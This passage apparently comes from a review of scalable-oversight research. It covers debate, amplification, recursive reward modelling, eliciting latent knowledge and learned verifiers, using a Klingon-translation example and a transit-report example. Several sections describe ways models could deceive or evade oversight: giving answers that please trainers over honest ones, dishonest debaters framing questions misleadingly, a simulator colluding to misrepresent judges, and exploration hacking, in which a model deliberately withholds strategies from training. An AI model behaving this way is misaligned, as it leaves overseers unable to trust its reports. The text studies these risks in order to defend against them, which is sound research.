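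The critic also worried that a simple falsehood would beat a complicated truth. Shah answered that the honest debater doesn't need to explain the whole truth at once, because he can begin by pointing out a flaw in the simple story. In the hardest case they discussed, both debaters know that accepted physics is wrong, but the dishonest one argues as if it were right. A judge who stopped the debate early would side with the dishonest debater. But the honest debater could keep showing her where the accepted theory fails and introduce the better one gradually. The critic eventually agreed with most of this.

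Shah's replies are convincing when a lie creates a problem that the judge can recognise. A physicist can show the judge an experiment whose result differed from the accepted prediction. But Alice has no single Klingon sentence in which "a minor success" is plainly the wrong meaning, and because the judge can't read Klingon, her sense of which meaning is more plausible is a very poor guide.

### Inaccessible information

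*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) describes a more general form of the problem. Suppose a model predicts very well what a person will say next. Its developers can compare its predictions with her words. The model may also represent what she is thinking, because that helps it predict what she says, but nobody can directly check a report of her thoughts. Christiano calls such information inaccessible.

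Information can be accessible because developers can check it themselves, or because a model that learns to give answers they can check also gives correct answers, without further training, to questions they can't check. For example, a model trained to predict what will happen tomorrow might also predict next month correctly, because it uses the same simulation of the world for both.

Christiano was unsure even about forecasts for next month. He thought it unlikely that a model trained to predict someone's words would spontaneously describe that person's thoughts, because turning its internal representation into an understandable description takes extra machinery. Similarly, developers can check whether a model predicts the next Klingon word, but a model that does this well won't automatically explain in English what the word means.

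Trainers could train the extra machinery by rewarding explanations that are plausible and consistent with one another. But a model could earn the same reward by predicting which answer would most please its trainers, rather than explaining what it knows "qapla" to mean. If it can already predict its trainers' judgments well, this may take less new machinery than honest translation. Whenever the truth looks odd to the trainers, the pleasing answer will also score higher than the honest one.

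A cautious judge could refuse to rely on inaccessible information. Christiano expected this to be a severe handicap. He compared it to a company that makes every decision by running tests on easily measured outcomes. Such a company would end up with code it couldn't maintain, customers whose goodwill it had used up, and trouble with regulators. He worried that people who limited themselves to accessible information would lose out to AI systems that also used inaccessible information in pursuit of other goals. He therefore doubted that either debate or amplification could be enough on its own.

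### Learning the prior

A month later Christiano was more hopeful, because he had a proposal, called learning the prior, in which a machine does the finding and people do the checking. A prior is a judgement of how plausible each hypothesis is before seeing the evidence. Neural networks have one implicitly, because training favours some explanations over others. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thinks they have the "wrong universal prior", one that doesn't capture what people believe.

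Suppose every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is standing on snow. Two rules fit the labels equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in its lower half. A network that learned the rule about white pixels would fail on a photograph of a husky on grass. A person who had never heard of huskies would still find the rule about dogs much more plausible.

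The proposal uses that human sense of plausibility as follows:

1. A machine proposes a hypothesis, z, such as a few pages of notes on Klingon grammar and vocabulary.
2. A person scores how plausible z is, before looking at the data.
3. She takes z as given and predicts the answer to one example at a time, such as the next word of a Klingon sentence. A model learns to imitate her, so she has to do this for only some of the examples.
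4. The machine searches for the z with the best combined score for plausibility and fit.
5. People use the winning z to answer a sample of new questions, and a model learns from them how to answer the rest.

The combined score is

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where P(z) is the plausibility of the hypothesis, x is an example, y is its correct answer, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person gives to y if she assumes z. The sum runs over all the examples. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

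Suppose Klingon verbs sometimes carry a certain ending, and two sets of notes differ only in how they explain it. In one, the ending marks the past tense. In the other, it means that the speaker saw the event happen. The person finds the past tense more natural and gives the two explanations priors of 0.9 and 0.1. She then reads ten sentences with the verb endings hidden and uses each set of notes to predict whether the ending is there. With the past-tense notes, she gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 each time, no better than a coin toss. With the eyewitness notes, she gives it 0.8. The results are:

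- past tense: 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0009
- eyewitness: 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0107

The odds are now about 12 to 1 in favour of the eyewitness explanation, which moved ahead at the fifth sentence. She might never have thought of it herself, and at first she considered it unlikely. She only had to say how plausible it was and what it implied about each sentence in turn.

With more data, her initial opinion would hardly matter. After 100 such sentences, the odds would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ to 1. But the prior decides between two hypotheses when they fit the data equally well and disagree about new cases, as the two rules about huskies do.

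### Where the proposal fails

The machine could cheat by submitting notes that list the endings in the ten sentences. Every prediction would then be certain and correct, so the list would win unless the person rated its plausibility below about 1 per cent. A careful person would, because there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists and she has no reason to expect this one. But a realistic hypothesis would contain thousands of connected claims, and people are bad at assigning probabilities to even much simpler statements.

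The notes would also be too long to read, because a network stores what it has learned in a vast number of weights, and notes that captured all of it might have to be about as large. Christiano suggested that a second model could produce any part of the notes on request. Two debaters could then argue about what the notes imply for one sentence, and quote only the parts that mattered. This would help with "qapla", because the judge would only have to decide what would follow if it meant a great success and how plausible that meaning was to begin with, rather than whether it was correct. But the debaters might again be unable to find the flaw in an argument about such a long text.

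Searching for good notes may also be much harder than training a network in the ordinary way. If so, developers who used the method would fall behind those who didn't. Christiano later thought that notes good enough to compete would have to look a lot like the network's weights, and that he might only have reframed the original problem.

One response is to make the network part of the hypothesis, with labels describing what each part does. A person could then use a component labelled "detects pointed ears" without knowing how it works, but she would have to notice wrong labels. If a component labelled "husky" responded to snow even when no ears, tail or fur were present, she could reject the label as implausible. This might work for a picture of a dog, but nobody knows which labels would let a person judge everything a large network has learned.

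The last step of the proposal has its own weakness, because a model can imitate people well on average and still fail disastrously on rare occasions. One reader gave an example in which people answer N questions for training and the model then answers 10N more of the same kind. If the model has a 1 in 10N chance of giving a catastrophic answer to each question, it has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none during training and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed. His proposal was meant to supply the right answers to train on, and developers would need other methods to prevent rare failures.

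### Eliciting latent knowledge

If readable notes can't replace what a network knows, developers might try to get the knowledge out of the network directly. The problem of how to do this is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes the task as extracting a model's latent information, which people may be unable to reach by default.

For Klingon, developers would need a training method that produces a model that reports what it understands, rather than one that gives whichever translation the judge will like. The judge would then have to assess the training method instead of the translation. She might be able to do that without learning any Klingon, but comparing the model's answers with her own judgement wouldn't be enough, since either kind of model could pass that test. When Christiano posed the translation problem, he knew of no strategy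 that would keep working as models became more capable.

A comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives two ways developers might still be safe. The knowledge people can use may be powerful enough that the model's other knowledge adds little, and ordinary safety margins cover the difference. Otherwise, developers need something like ELK to work so that they can restrict the model to acting on knowledge people can interpret.

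Some readers of Christiano's essay doubted that there is always a fact to report. If there is no single correct account of what somebody is thinking, no method could extract it. Another reader pointed out that an honest model still has to choose which true statements to make, how precisely to state them and what context to give. Those choices require some idea of what its listener wants, so honest reporting may not be much simpler than telling people what they want to hear. The problem with "qapla" remains despite these objections, since some translations are surely better than others, but the objections make it harder to say exactly what a successful method would do.

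### Good human input

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what the UK AI Security Institute's approach requires of human judges. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In their sketch, an AI system does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for instance by producing false results. They make assumptions about how thoroughly the debaters explore possible strategies, about obfuscated arguments, and about "good human input". Good human input means that human answers, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that people have to judge.

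Buhl and colleagues can't compare the system's answers with the truth, because nobody can check many of them directly. They therefore imagine a procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every path through them. It would take far too much computation to run, but debate is supposed to produce nearly the same answers. For those answers to be true, the imaginary procedure must usually reach the truth, which depends on whether the judge answers well.

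They expect random mistakes, but not systematic ones, to cancel out during training. If each of 101 judges independently has a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the question plays on a common bias and each judge's chance falls to 40 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and adding more judges will make a wrong majority more likely.

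A developer would have to show that the systematic error is small both between human answers and the truth and between the simulation and the human answers. To check the human answers, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates. In mathematics, the results could be compared with known answers, but judges who do well there may not do well elsewhere. In other fields, researchers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Nobody knows how small the error has to be. For the simulation, the main worry is that the simulator would deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Since the simulator doesn't need superhuman abilities, a developer might be able to show that it isn't capable of this.

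The sketch avoids part of the problem by restricting the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. Buhl and colleagues expect less moral and emotional bias on these topics, though judges would still make errors of reasoning. But the restriction doesn't remove learned regularities. An experienced researcher may feel sure that an experiment will fail without being able to say why, and a model trained on reports of thousands of experiments may likewise predict results without being able to explain its predictions.

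Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may know some truths only from having seen many examples. They treat this mainly as a limit on which questions debate can answer, and they worry more about false claims with persuasive arguments behind them. For example, an argument may use the same term in different senses. Cross-examination was meant to expose this, but prover-estimator debate has no defence against it. Their priorities make sense if the system gives no answer when it has no argument. But if a judge has to choose between "great" and "minor" without an argument, her guess becomes the reward, and training will teach the model to match it.

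Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can still choose which true premises the judge hears. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the safety case, and describe the whole argument as not very strong with current techniques.

### Planning for systematic errors

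Buhl and colleagues suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges more carefully, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be wrong. Researchers at the institute have worked out a version of blocking that applies when nobody knows which answers are wrong. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions incorrectly.

Alice argues for a claim, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose any rule that picks out up to a fraction ε of questions, say 1 per cent. If the debate consults a person on one of those questions, Bob can replace the person's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any 1 per cent of questions, so an argument that depends on one doubtful human answer will fail.

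Bob's rule could be far too long to write down, so the protocol uses a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, in its place. Cliff is reset before each question and then decides whether to reject it. He is also tested on a random sample of questions to check that he rejects no more than 1 per cent. As in cross-examination, resetting the copy stops Bob from changing his rule to suit the argument. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and it's unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have realistic limits on computation.

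The researchers also have to decide which questions the 1 per cent refers to. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters may steer every debate towards that 1 per cent. The judge could then be wrong every time, even though the assumption is true. The researchers could instead measure errors on the questions that debates end on. They can observe these questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

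A reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that teams of experts could sometimes spend much longer on a question and get a more accurate answer for comparison. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. The reply included the caveat that this second method would set ε by what keeps the system competitive rather than by what makes it safe.

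The reader also suspected that Bob could block good arguments on any narrow topic. Questions about Klingon, for example, make up far less than 1 per cent of all the questions people normally answer. If ε is a fraction of all of those, Bob can replace every human answer about Klingon, and Alice will lose the debate about "qapla" even if she is right.

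## Who does the finding in recursive oversight and in training

Before a judge can accept or reject a premise, someone has to divide the original question into parts small enough for her to settle. The overseer does this in amplification, and the debaters do it in debate. In recursive reward modelling, the overseer decides which aspects of an answer to examine and AI assistants examine them.

Suppose an AI system has written a 300-page report recommending that a city build a tram line instead of running more buses. A table on page 212 double-counts passengers who change from a bus to a tram, and without that mistake the comparison would favor buses. A city official has to decide whether to accept the report, but she can't check all of it herself.

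### Amplification: the overseer asks the questions

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the amplification step as a human answering a question with access to a model. In the version Christiano and colleagues tested, one round goes as follows:

1. The official thinks of a sub-question that would help her, such as which design costs less.
2. A copy of the current model answers it. She reads the answer and thinks of the next sub-question, until she has asked a fixed number.
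3. She combines the answers into a verdict on the report.
4. The model trains on the original question paired with her verdict, so that it learns to answer the whole question in one step.

A second model learns to predict which sub-questions she asks and how she combines the answers. It then replaces her on most of the training questions.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the official can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. The model learns to copy those simple answers, which lets her answer slightly harder questions, and the model then learns to copy those answers too. If every question splits into three, after five levels the model is imitating a team that works through 243 small questions, although nobody writes out more than one level at a time. The official doesn't have to read the whole report, because each sub-question can concern a smaller part of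 it, down to a single table.

Christiano and colleagues sketch a decomposition for comparing two transit designs, starting with usefulness, cost and risks. Estimating usefulness includes forecasting how many people will travel, and that step includes a reminder to correct the current figures for measurement problems. An official who followed this list would have a fair chance of finding the double counting. An official who asked only whether the forecast followed from the tables would miss it, because the correct answer to that question is "yes".

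The experiments avoided this difficulty by using a hand-written program in place of the human. One of the five tasks gave the model a rule that sends each of 64 positions to another, and asked where a position ends up after, say, 40 applications. The program always split such a question in half, asking where the position ends up after 20 applications and where the resulting position ends up after 20 more. The model learned this task from about 7,000 decompositions, and learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide up real problems. They also argue that dividing a task is strictly easier than solving it unaided. Even if so, a person who thinks to ask whether the report counts anyone twice has already done most of what finding the mistake requires.

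### Debate: the debaters propose the division

Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used in 2019, each debater supports its position with two to four claims. Each then objects to specific claims the other made or to how the other's whole argument is put together. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, the debate moves to one of the challenged objections, and the judge decides the debate based on the last round. Here, Bob has to find page 212, while the official only has to see that the same passengers appear in two rows.

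A debater who divides the question can also leave things out. In the physics debates, the dishonest side often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true claims. Alice could divide the choice of transit system into speed, comfort and construction cost, win on all three, and never mention running costs. Bob would find no false claim to attack and would have to object to the division itself. Barnes and colleagues found that debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack, so they had both sides present their own arguments at the same time.

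Christiano and colleagues see who answers the sub-questions as the largest conceptual difference between the two methods. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one and is trained only to answer that question well. In debate, a debater committed to one side answers them. Amplification therefore gives a copy no incentive to hide the mistake on page 212 when the official asks about it, but the copy won't look there unless she asks, whereas Bob has a reason to look.

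### Recursive reward modelling: assistants help with the rating

In recursive reward modelling, the official trains the system that writes the reports, using her rating of each report as the reward. She first trains assistants on tasks she can judge alone. In an example from Leike and colleagues, an assistant reviews a research paper, checking whether the experiments were done properly and whether the paper is accurate about the results, clear, and new. For the transit report, one assistant might check the forecast and another the costs. The official decides what the assistants should look for, and they find the flaws.

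The assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. Summarising the report meets this condition. Confirming that a forecast has no double counting may not, since the assistant might have to rebuild the forecast. Leike and colleagues accept that a yes-or-no answer can be as hard to evaluate as to produce, but they say that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. This works well when the assistant says the forecast is wrong, because it can point to the two rows. When the assistant says the forecast is right, its explanation is a long argument in which every step matters, so the official faces the difficulties described in the previous sections.

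The list of aspects also has to be complete. If no assistant examines running costs, training will favour reports that understate them whenever this improves the ratings on other aspects. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions. If the first agent left out running costs, the second would have to notice.

### How an error reaches the next level

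Suppose the model in amplification answers the simplest questions correctly 99 per cent of the time, and every harder question needs three correct sub-answers. If errors are independent and nothing else goes wrong, accuracy falls to 97 per cent at the next level, then to 91, 76, 44 and 9 per cent at the levels after that. If each answer is instead a majority vote among three sub-answers, the error rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent after one level. Whether errors grow therefore depends on how sensitive each answer is to mistakes in its sub-answers, which also determines which arguments the newer debate protocols can handle.

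Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this. At each depth, the human-and-model team was slightly less accurate than the model alone was one level down, because the team needed several sub-answers to all be correct. The loss stayed small because the model kept improving on the easier questions. Training moved on to larger problems only once the model could reproduce 85 per cent of its training answers.

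Leike and colleagues hope that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could keep errors from growing. If someone could show that each step preserves alignment, the whole chain would be aligned by mathematical induction. But having a group of agents vote helps only when they make different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones.

An omitted question does a different kind of damage. If the official never asks about double counting, the model that predicts her questions learns not to ask either, and the mistake goes unnoticed in thousands of training examples whose sub-answers are all correct. In recursive reward modelling, an assistant that misses the double counting approves the table, and the writer learns that such tables earn high ratings. If that writer later helps to evaluate a harder task, it may miss the same mistake. In a debate, one wrong ruling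 on the final claim decides the dispute, and training reinforces the strategy that won.

### Selecting from what a model produces

All three methods use a judge's verdicts for training. A verdict can reward an answer only after some model has produced it. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, it takes a million samples on average to get a correct answer. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first million samples contain none, and it takes about three million to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

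The verifier also has to be extremely accurate. If only one sample in a million is good and the verifier accepts one bad answer in 1,000, it will accept about 1,000 bad answers for each good one.

Checking partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search takes. Suppose a solution has six steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It will produce the whole solution once in a million attempts on average. If a verifier can check each step before the model goes on to the next, the model needs an average of ten attempts per step, or 60 in total. A good decomposition can therefore make an answer easier to find as well as to check, provided somebody knows what the steps are.

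### Why reinforcement learning may profit from easier checking

Developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the one she prefers. Offline methods adjust the model directly to fit these choices. Online methods first train a reward model on the pairs, then have the language model write new answers and reinforce those that the reward model scores highly. Online methods usually work better. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why. The extra stage can't add information about what people want, because the language model writes the new answers itself and the reward model that scores them is trained on the same pairs.

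Both methods can use the same formula for the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and a lead of one point gives a probability of 73 per cent. An online method learns the scores with a separate reward model. In the simplest offline method, an answer's score is the logarithm of the language model's probability of writing it. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the language model, and both methods optimise perfectly, the two methods produce the same language model.

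Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference in practice to tasks that have a simple verifier but no simple generator. In satisfiability, for example, a learner could pick up the rule that every clause needs a true term from a modest number of examples, but learning directly how to write down a working assignment for any formula would be much harder. A learner that has the rule can search for assignments that satisfy it and ignore all the other ways of fitting the examples. They suggest that reinforcement learning similarly narrows the search to generators that are best according to some fairly simple verifier.

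Swamy and colleagues tested this and several rival explanations by training models to summarise text. The results counted against the idea that online training works better only because it keeps the model closer to its starting point, because fresh samples make the computation easier, or because a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. They don't claim to have ruled these factors out, and they describe their own hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it.

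The hypothesis explains how an easy check can help a model learn to find, but a simple verifier can still be wrong, and training will exploit the verifier's mistakes, as it did in the Atari games.

### Arguments that a debater never tries

The proofs about debate describe what happens when both debaters play well, so a developer who relies on them has to show that training produced such debaters. In the safety case described earlier, Buhl and colleagues require training to get close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could earn noticeably more by changing its overall way of playing. Rewards that have stopped rising are only weak evidence of this, since training can also stall when neither debater tries a better strategy.

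Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They call it "mostly a hunch" that this is a bigger danger than other ways of missing the equilibrium. Suppose Bob can see the mistake on page 212 but never mentions it. Alice keeps winning with the flawed forecast, both debaters' rewards level off, and the official sees nothing wrong.

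They therefore want exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to sample a trusted model many times and see whether its best sample beats what the debaters do. If one sample in 50 contains a winning objection, 100 samples will include one 87 per cent of the time. If only one in a million does, the figure is 0.01 per cent, so this test can't rule out a rare but decisive argument. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't missing large rewards, unless he is still holding back.

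Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap. They are still optimistic, because whether a model is forgoing reward is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming.

### A verdict without directions

Even a debater that explores willingly may get little help from the judge's verdicts. One critic of debate imagined a judge who can add only two numbers at a time, and debaters who have to convince her of the sum of a long list. For example, the numbers 3, 9, 4, 7, 8, 2, 6 and 5 add up to 44. As in the debate about counting primes, the honest debater should split his total into 23 for the first half and 21 for the second, so that his opponent has to dispute one of them.

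Early in training, neither debater has learned to do this. The judge can confirm that 23 and 21 make 44, but she has no reason to trust either subtotal, because at this stage nobody would catch a false one. If she votes for whichever total seems more likely, the honest debater gains nothing from breaking his total into subtotals. Late in training, the first speaker may be nearly always right. The judge will then tend to believe him without a breakdown, and giving one only gives the opponent more to attack.

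One of the designers of debate replied that the judge should follow a different rule. When N + 1 steps remain and nobody challenges a statement, she should assume that its author could have defended it in a debate of N steps. Under this rule, a debater who gives subtotals beats one who refuses to. The debaters can start with pairs, which the judge can check herself, then move on to lists of four and lists of eight, so that every verdict relies on skills they already have. This answers the objection for sums, but he conceded that for other subjects it is an open question how much the judge can conclude when a statement survives a debate of a given length.

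### Learning from an unknown judge

Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, instead treat the judge as something the debaters have to learn about. In each round:

1. A new yes-or-no question arrives, and Alice proposes an answer.
2. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
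3. The judge reads them and announces "yes" or "no".
4. If Alice's proposed answer was false, it counts as a mistake, but nobody tells the debaters.

The judge follows a fixed rule. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have a list of possible rules and know only that hers is on it. Her rule also defines the truth, because every question has exactly one answer that Alice could get her to accept whatever Bob replied. A verdict can still be false if Alice picks a poor argument or Bob misses a good reply.

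A simple case shows how a lazy opponent can prevent learning. Alice has one question to answer and two arguments to choose from. If she uses the strong argument, the judge announces the true answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the weak one, the judge announces whichever answer Bob argues for. Alice doesn't know which argument is strong, so a quarter of the time she starts with both the false answer and the weak argument. If Bob then simply agrees with her, she wins every round and has no reason to change, so she keeps giving the false answer forever.

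Bob's usual objective is to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. It permits this behaviour because in that case Alice argues perfectly and Bob loses every round whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses he could have avoided, which they call regret. Bob then has to argue against Alice every time, and she loses only 1.5 rounds on average before she finds the true answer and the strong argument. They prove that the number of mistakes never exceeds the two debaters' total regret.

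This isn't always enough. In another example, one special question has an unknown answer, and the judge announces that answer whatever the debaters argue. The answer to every other question is "no", but Alice can defend "no" only by guessing which of two arguments works for that question. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they hear the answer to the special question the first time it comes up. Opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time forever. Alice can always lose half her rounds to new ordinary questions, so guessing at random on the special question in every round doesn't make her worst case any worse.

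Lechner and colleagues say that adversarial debaters cannot learn in such cases, but their theorem shows only that this objective allows a debater not to learn. An Alice trained by ordinary reinforcement would soon learn that one answer to the special question always loses.

They suggest that training debaters to cooperate may be promising. In their model, cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible. A developer can't reward that directly, because nobody reveals the true answers, so the debaters would already have to want the truth, which is what oversight is supposed to bring about.

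### What a few wrong verdicts cost

For cooperating debaters who don't choose at random, Lechner and colleagues define a number, d, called the debate learning dimension. They use a tree of every possible course the rounds could take. The debaters choose their answers and arguments, and an adversary chooses the questions and any verdicts that still fit some rule on the list. Because the true answers stay hidden, the adversary can wait until the end to pick the remaining rule under which the debaters made the most mistakes. d is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force when the debaters play as well as possible.

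Suppose the same question comes up in every round and there are 20 possible arguments. Either the true answer is "no" and the judge always says "no", or the true answer is "yes" and exactly one argument, which the debaters don't know, makes her say "yes". Each debate has room for two arguments, so the debaters can try all 20 in ten rounds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they make five mistakes whichever answer is true. No fixed plan guarantees fewer, so d is 5.

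If an adversary can change up to k = 10 verdicts from "yes" to "no", a single "no" no longer rules out an argument. The debaters have to try each argument 11 times, which takes 110 rounds and leads to 55 mistakes. In general this plan leads to d(k + 1) mistakes, and Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there are cases where any plan leads to at least on the order of dk mistakes. The constant in their proof is too high, because a learner who answers "no" until the judge says "yes" averages only about half as many mistakes as the proof states against the adversary they describe, but the number still grows in proportion to dk.

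The paper also gives a method that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the best learner and uses their majority answer. In each round it uses the arguments of one randomly chosen copy and shows the verdict only to that copy, so each corrupted verdict can mislead only one copy.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction. If the question above came up repeatedly and 10 of the announced answers were wrong, a learner who followed the majority so far would make at most 21 mistakes, however many arguments there were. More generally, the number of mistakes is at most k plus a term of order √(kL) + L, where L is the counterpart of d for ordinary learning. With L = 5 and 1 per cent of answers wrong, the learner's error rate settles at about 1 per cent, whereas debaters with d = 5 and 1 per cent of verdicts wrong can have an error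 rate of the order of 5 per cent that never improves. In the example, debaters learn from nearly every verdict only that two particular arguments failed, and the adversary can corrupt the few verdicts that would have been more informative.

Random errors can also be enough to stop debaters from learning the answer. In another example, all questions have the same answer, and three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead the judge to it. Debaters who choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if a random third of verdicts are wrong whatever the arguments, the judge announces the true answer with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Her verdicts then carry no information, and the debaters can do no better than toss a coin. An ordinary learner who saw the correct answer two-thirds of the time would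 soon work it out.

Nobody can calculate d for a human judge, because that would require listing every way she might respond to every possible argument.

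## When generator and checker are both learned models

People are too slow to judge every answer a model gives in training, so developers often use another language model, or the same model with a different prompt, as the checker. They can't infer from P ≠ NP whether this will work.

Sudoku is a good test case because a completed grid is much easier to check than to produce. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked language models to solve small 4 × 4 puzzles and then check their own solutions. The largest version of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2 solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, but 25.8 per cent of the solutions it approved were correct. A version about a tenth of the size solved 2.1 per cent, and checking did not improve its results.

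The complexity argument compares exact procedures, but a language model generates its check as text, just as it generates its answer, using weights trained on the same data. To check a 4 × 4 grid, the model has to inspect four rows, four columns and four boxes. If it inspects each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it inspects all 12 without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time.

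Complexity theory also describes how the work grows, in the worst case, as problems get larger. Only 288 completed 4 × 4 grids exist, so a program could solve any of these puzzles by trying them all. No theorem implies that checking must be easier than solving for a neural network at that size. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models were better at checking mathematics than at checking sudoku because their training data contained many examples of people checking mathematics. If so, how easy a task is for a learned checker depends on its training data as well as on the task.

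### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues measure the benefit of checking with a quantity they call the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator and g is the checker. J(f) is the average true score of the generator's answers, which is its accuracy if every answer is right or wrong. The checker gives each answer a score, û_g, and w turns that score into a weight. f[w(û_g)] stands for the generator's answers after this reweighting. In the simplest case, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected ones get 0, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. When a model checks its own answers, f and g are the same.

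Suppose a model answers a question 1,000 times and is right 400 times. The checker accepts 80 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, leaving 320 correct answers and 180 wrong ones. Accuracy is 40 per cent across all the answers and 64 per cent (320/500) among the accepted ones, a gap of 24 percentage points.

In general, if p is the original accuracy, t is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and q is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

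accuracy after filtering = pt / (pt + (1 − p)q)

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/q. It therefore gains nothing when t and q are equal, whether the checker is lenient or strict, and it does harm when q is larger. With an original accuracy of 40 per cent, some possible results are:

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers left out of 1,000 | Accuracy after filtering | Gap in points |
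|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 500 | 64% | +24 |
| 80% | 80% | 800 | 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 40% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 560 | 36% | −4 |
| 10% | 1% | 46 | 87% | +47 |

The checker in the last row gives the right verdict on only 63 per cent of answers, compared with 74 per cent for the checker in the top row. It is still the better filter if the developer can accept losing most of the correct answers. A checker's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help.

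The gap is also zero if the model gives the same answer every time, because then there is nothing to choose between. An overseer might still value a checker, since she could use it to decide whether to reject the answer. Song and colleagues' formula doesn't count that benefit.

A model that is already 99 per cent accurate can gain at most one point. They therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. In the example, accuracy rose by 24 points out of a possible 60, so the relative gap is 40 per cent.

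### Slips and misconceptions

On school and competition mathematics, Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from a model and had it check each answer once. The smallest models mostly gained nothing from checking. Medium-sized and large models gained consistently if they reasoned in words before giving a verdict, and with some checking methods the relative gap grew steadily with training compute. The models were lenient, however, and when they marked answers out of 10, they gave 10 more often than any other mark.

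A model can also train on the answers it has accepted, produce new ones and check those. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of this, about as quickly for large models as for small ones.

Shared errors could produce this result. Suppose that the 600 wrong answers in the example consist of 400 slips, which the model usually catches when checking, and 200 misconceptions, which it can't distinguish from correct answers. It accepts 5 per cent of the slips and 80 per cent of the misconceptions, which gives the same 180 wrong answers as before. If the model learns to reproduce exactly the mixture it accepted, the next round raises accuracy from 64 to 66.5 per cent. Further rounds can never raise it above 66.7 per cent, because almost no slips remain and the checker accepts misconceptions as often as correct answers. If the checker had instead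 accepted 30 per cent of each kind of wrong answer, three rounds would have raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

Song and colleagues found some evidence that their models were settling on wrong answers in this way. After several rounds, a model was more likely to answer a question correctly within a few attempts, but less likely to do so within a large number of attempts. They suggest that the model failed to recognise correct answers it rarely produced, so training gradually removed them.

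### Recognising a fact and recalling it

People can often recognise a name they couldn't recall. Song and colleagues expected no comparable difference in language models, because a model has either learned a piece of trivia or it hasn't. They tested this on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent correctly, and filtering gained less than one point at every model size.

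Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, reached a different result by controlling what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained eight open models on these sentences, two sizes from each of four families. The models then had to produce each fact, accept a correct statement of it and reject a false one. None of these question formats appeared in the training data.

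Recognition came first in all the families and at both sizes. For part of training, a model could judge statements well above chance even when they concerned facts it could hardly ever produce. This gap usually shrank with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts but kept much more of their ability to recognise them.

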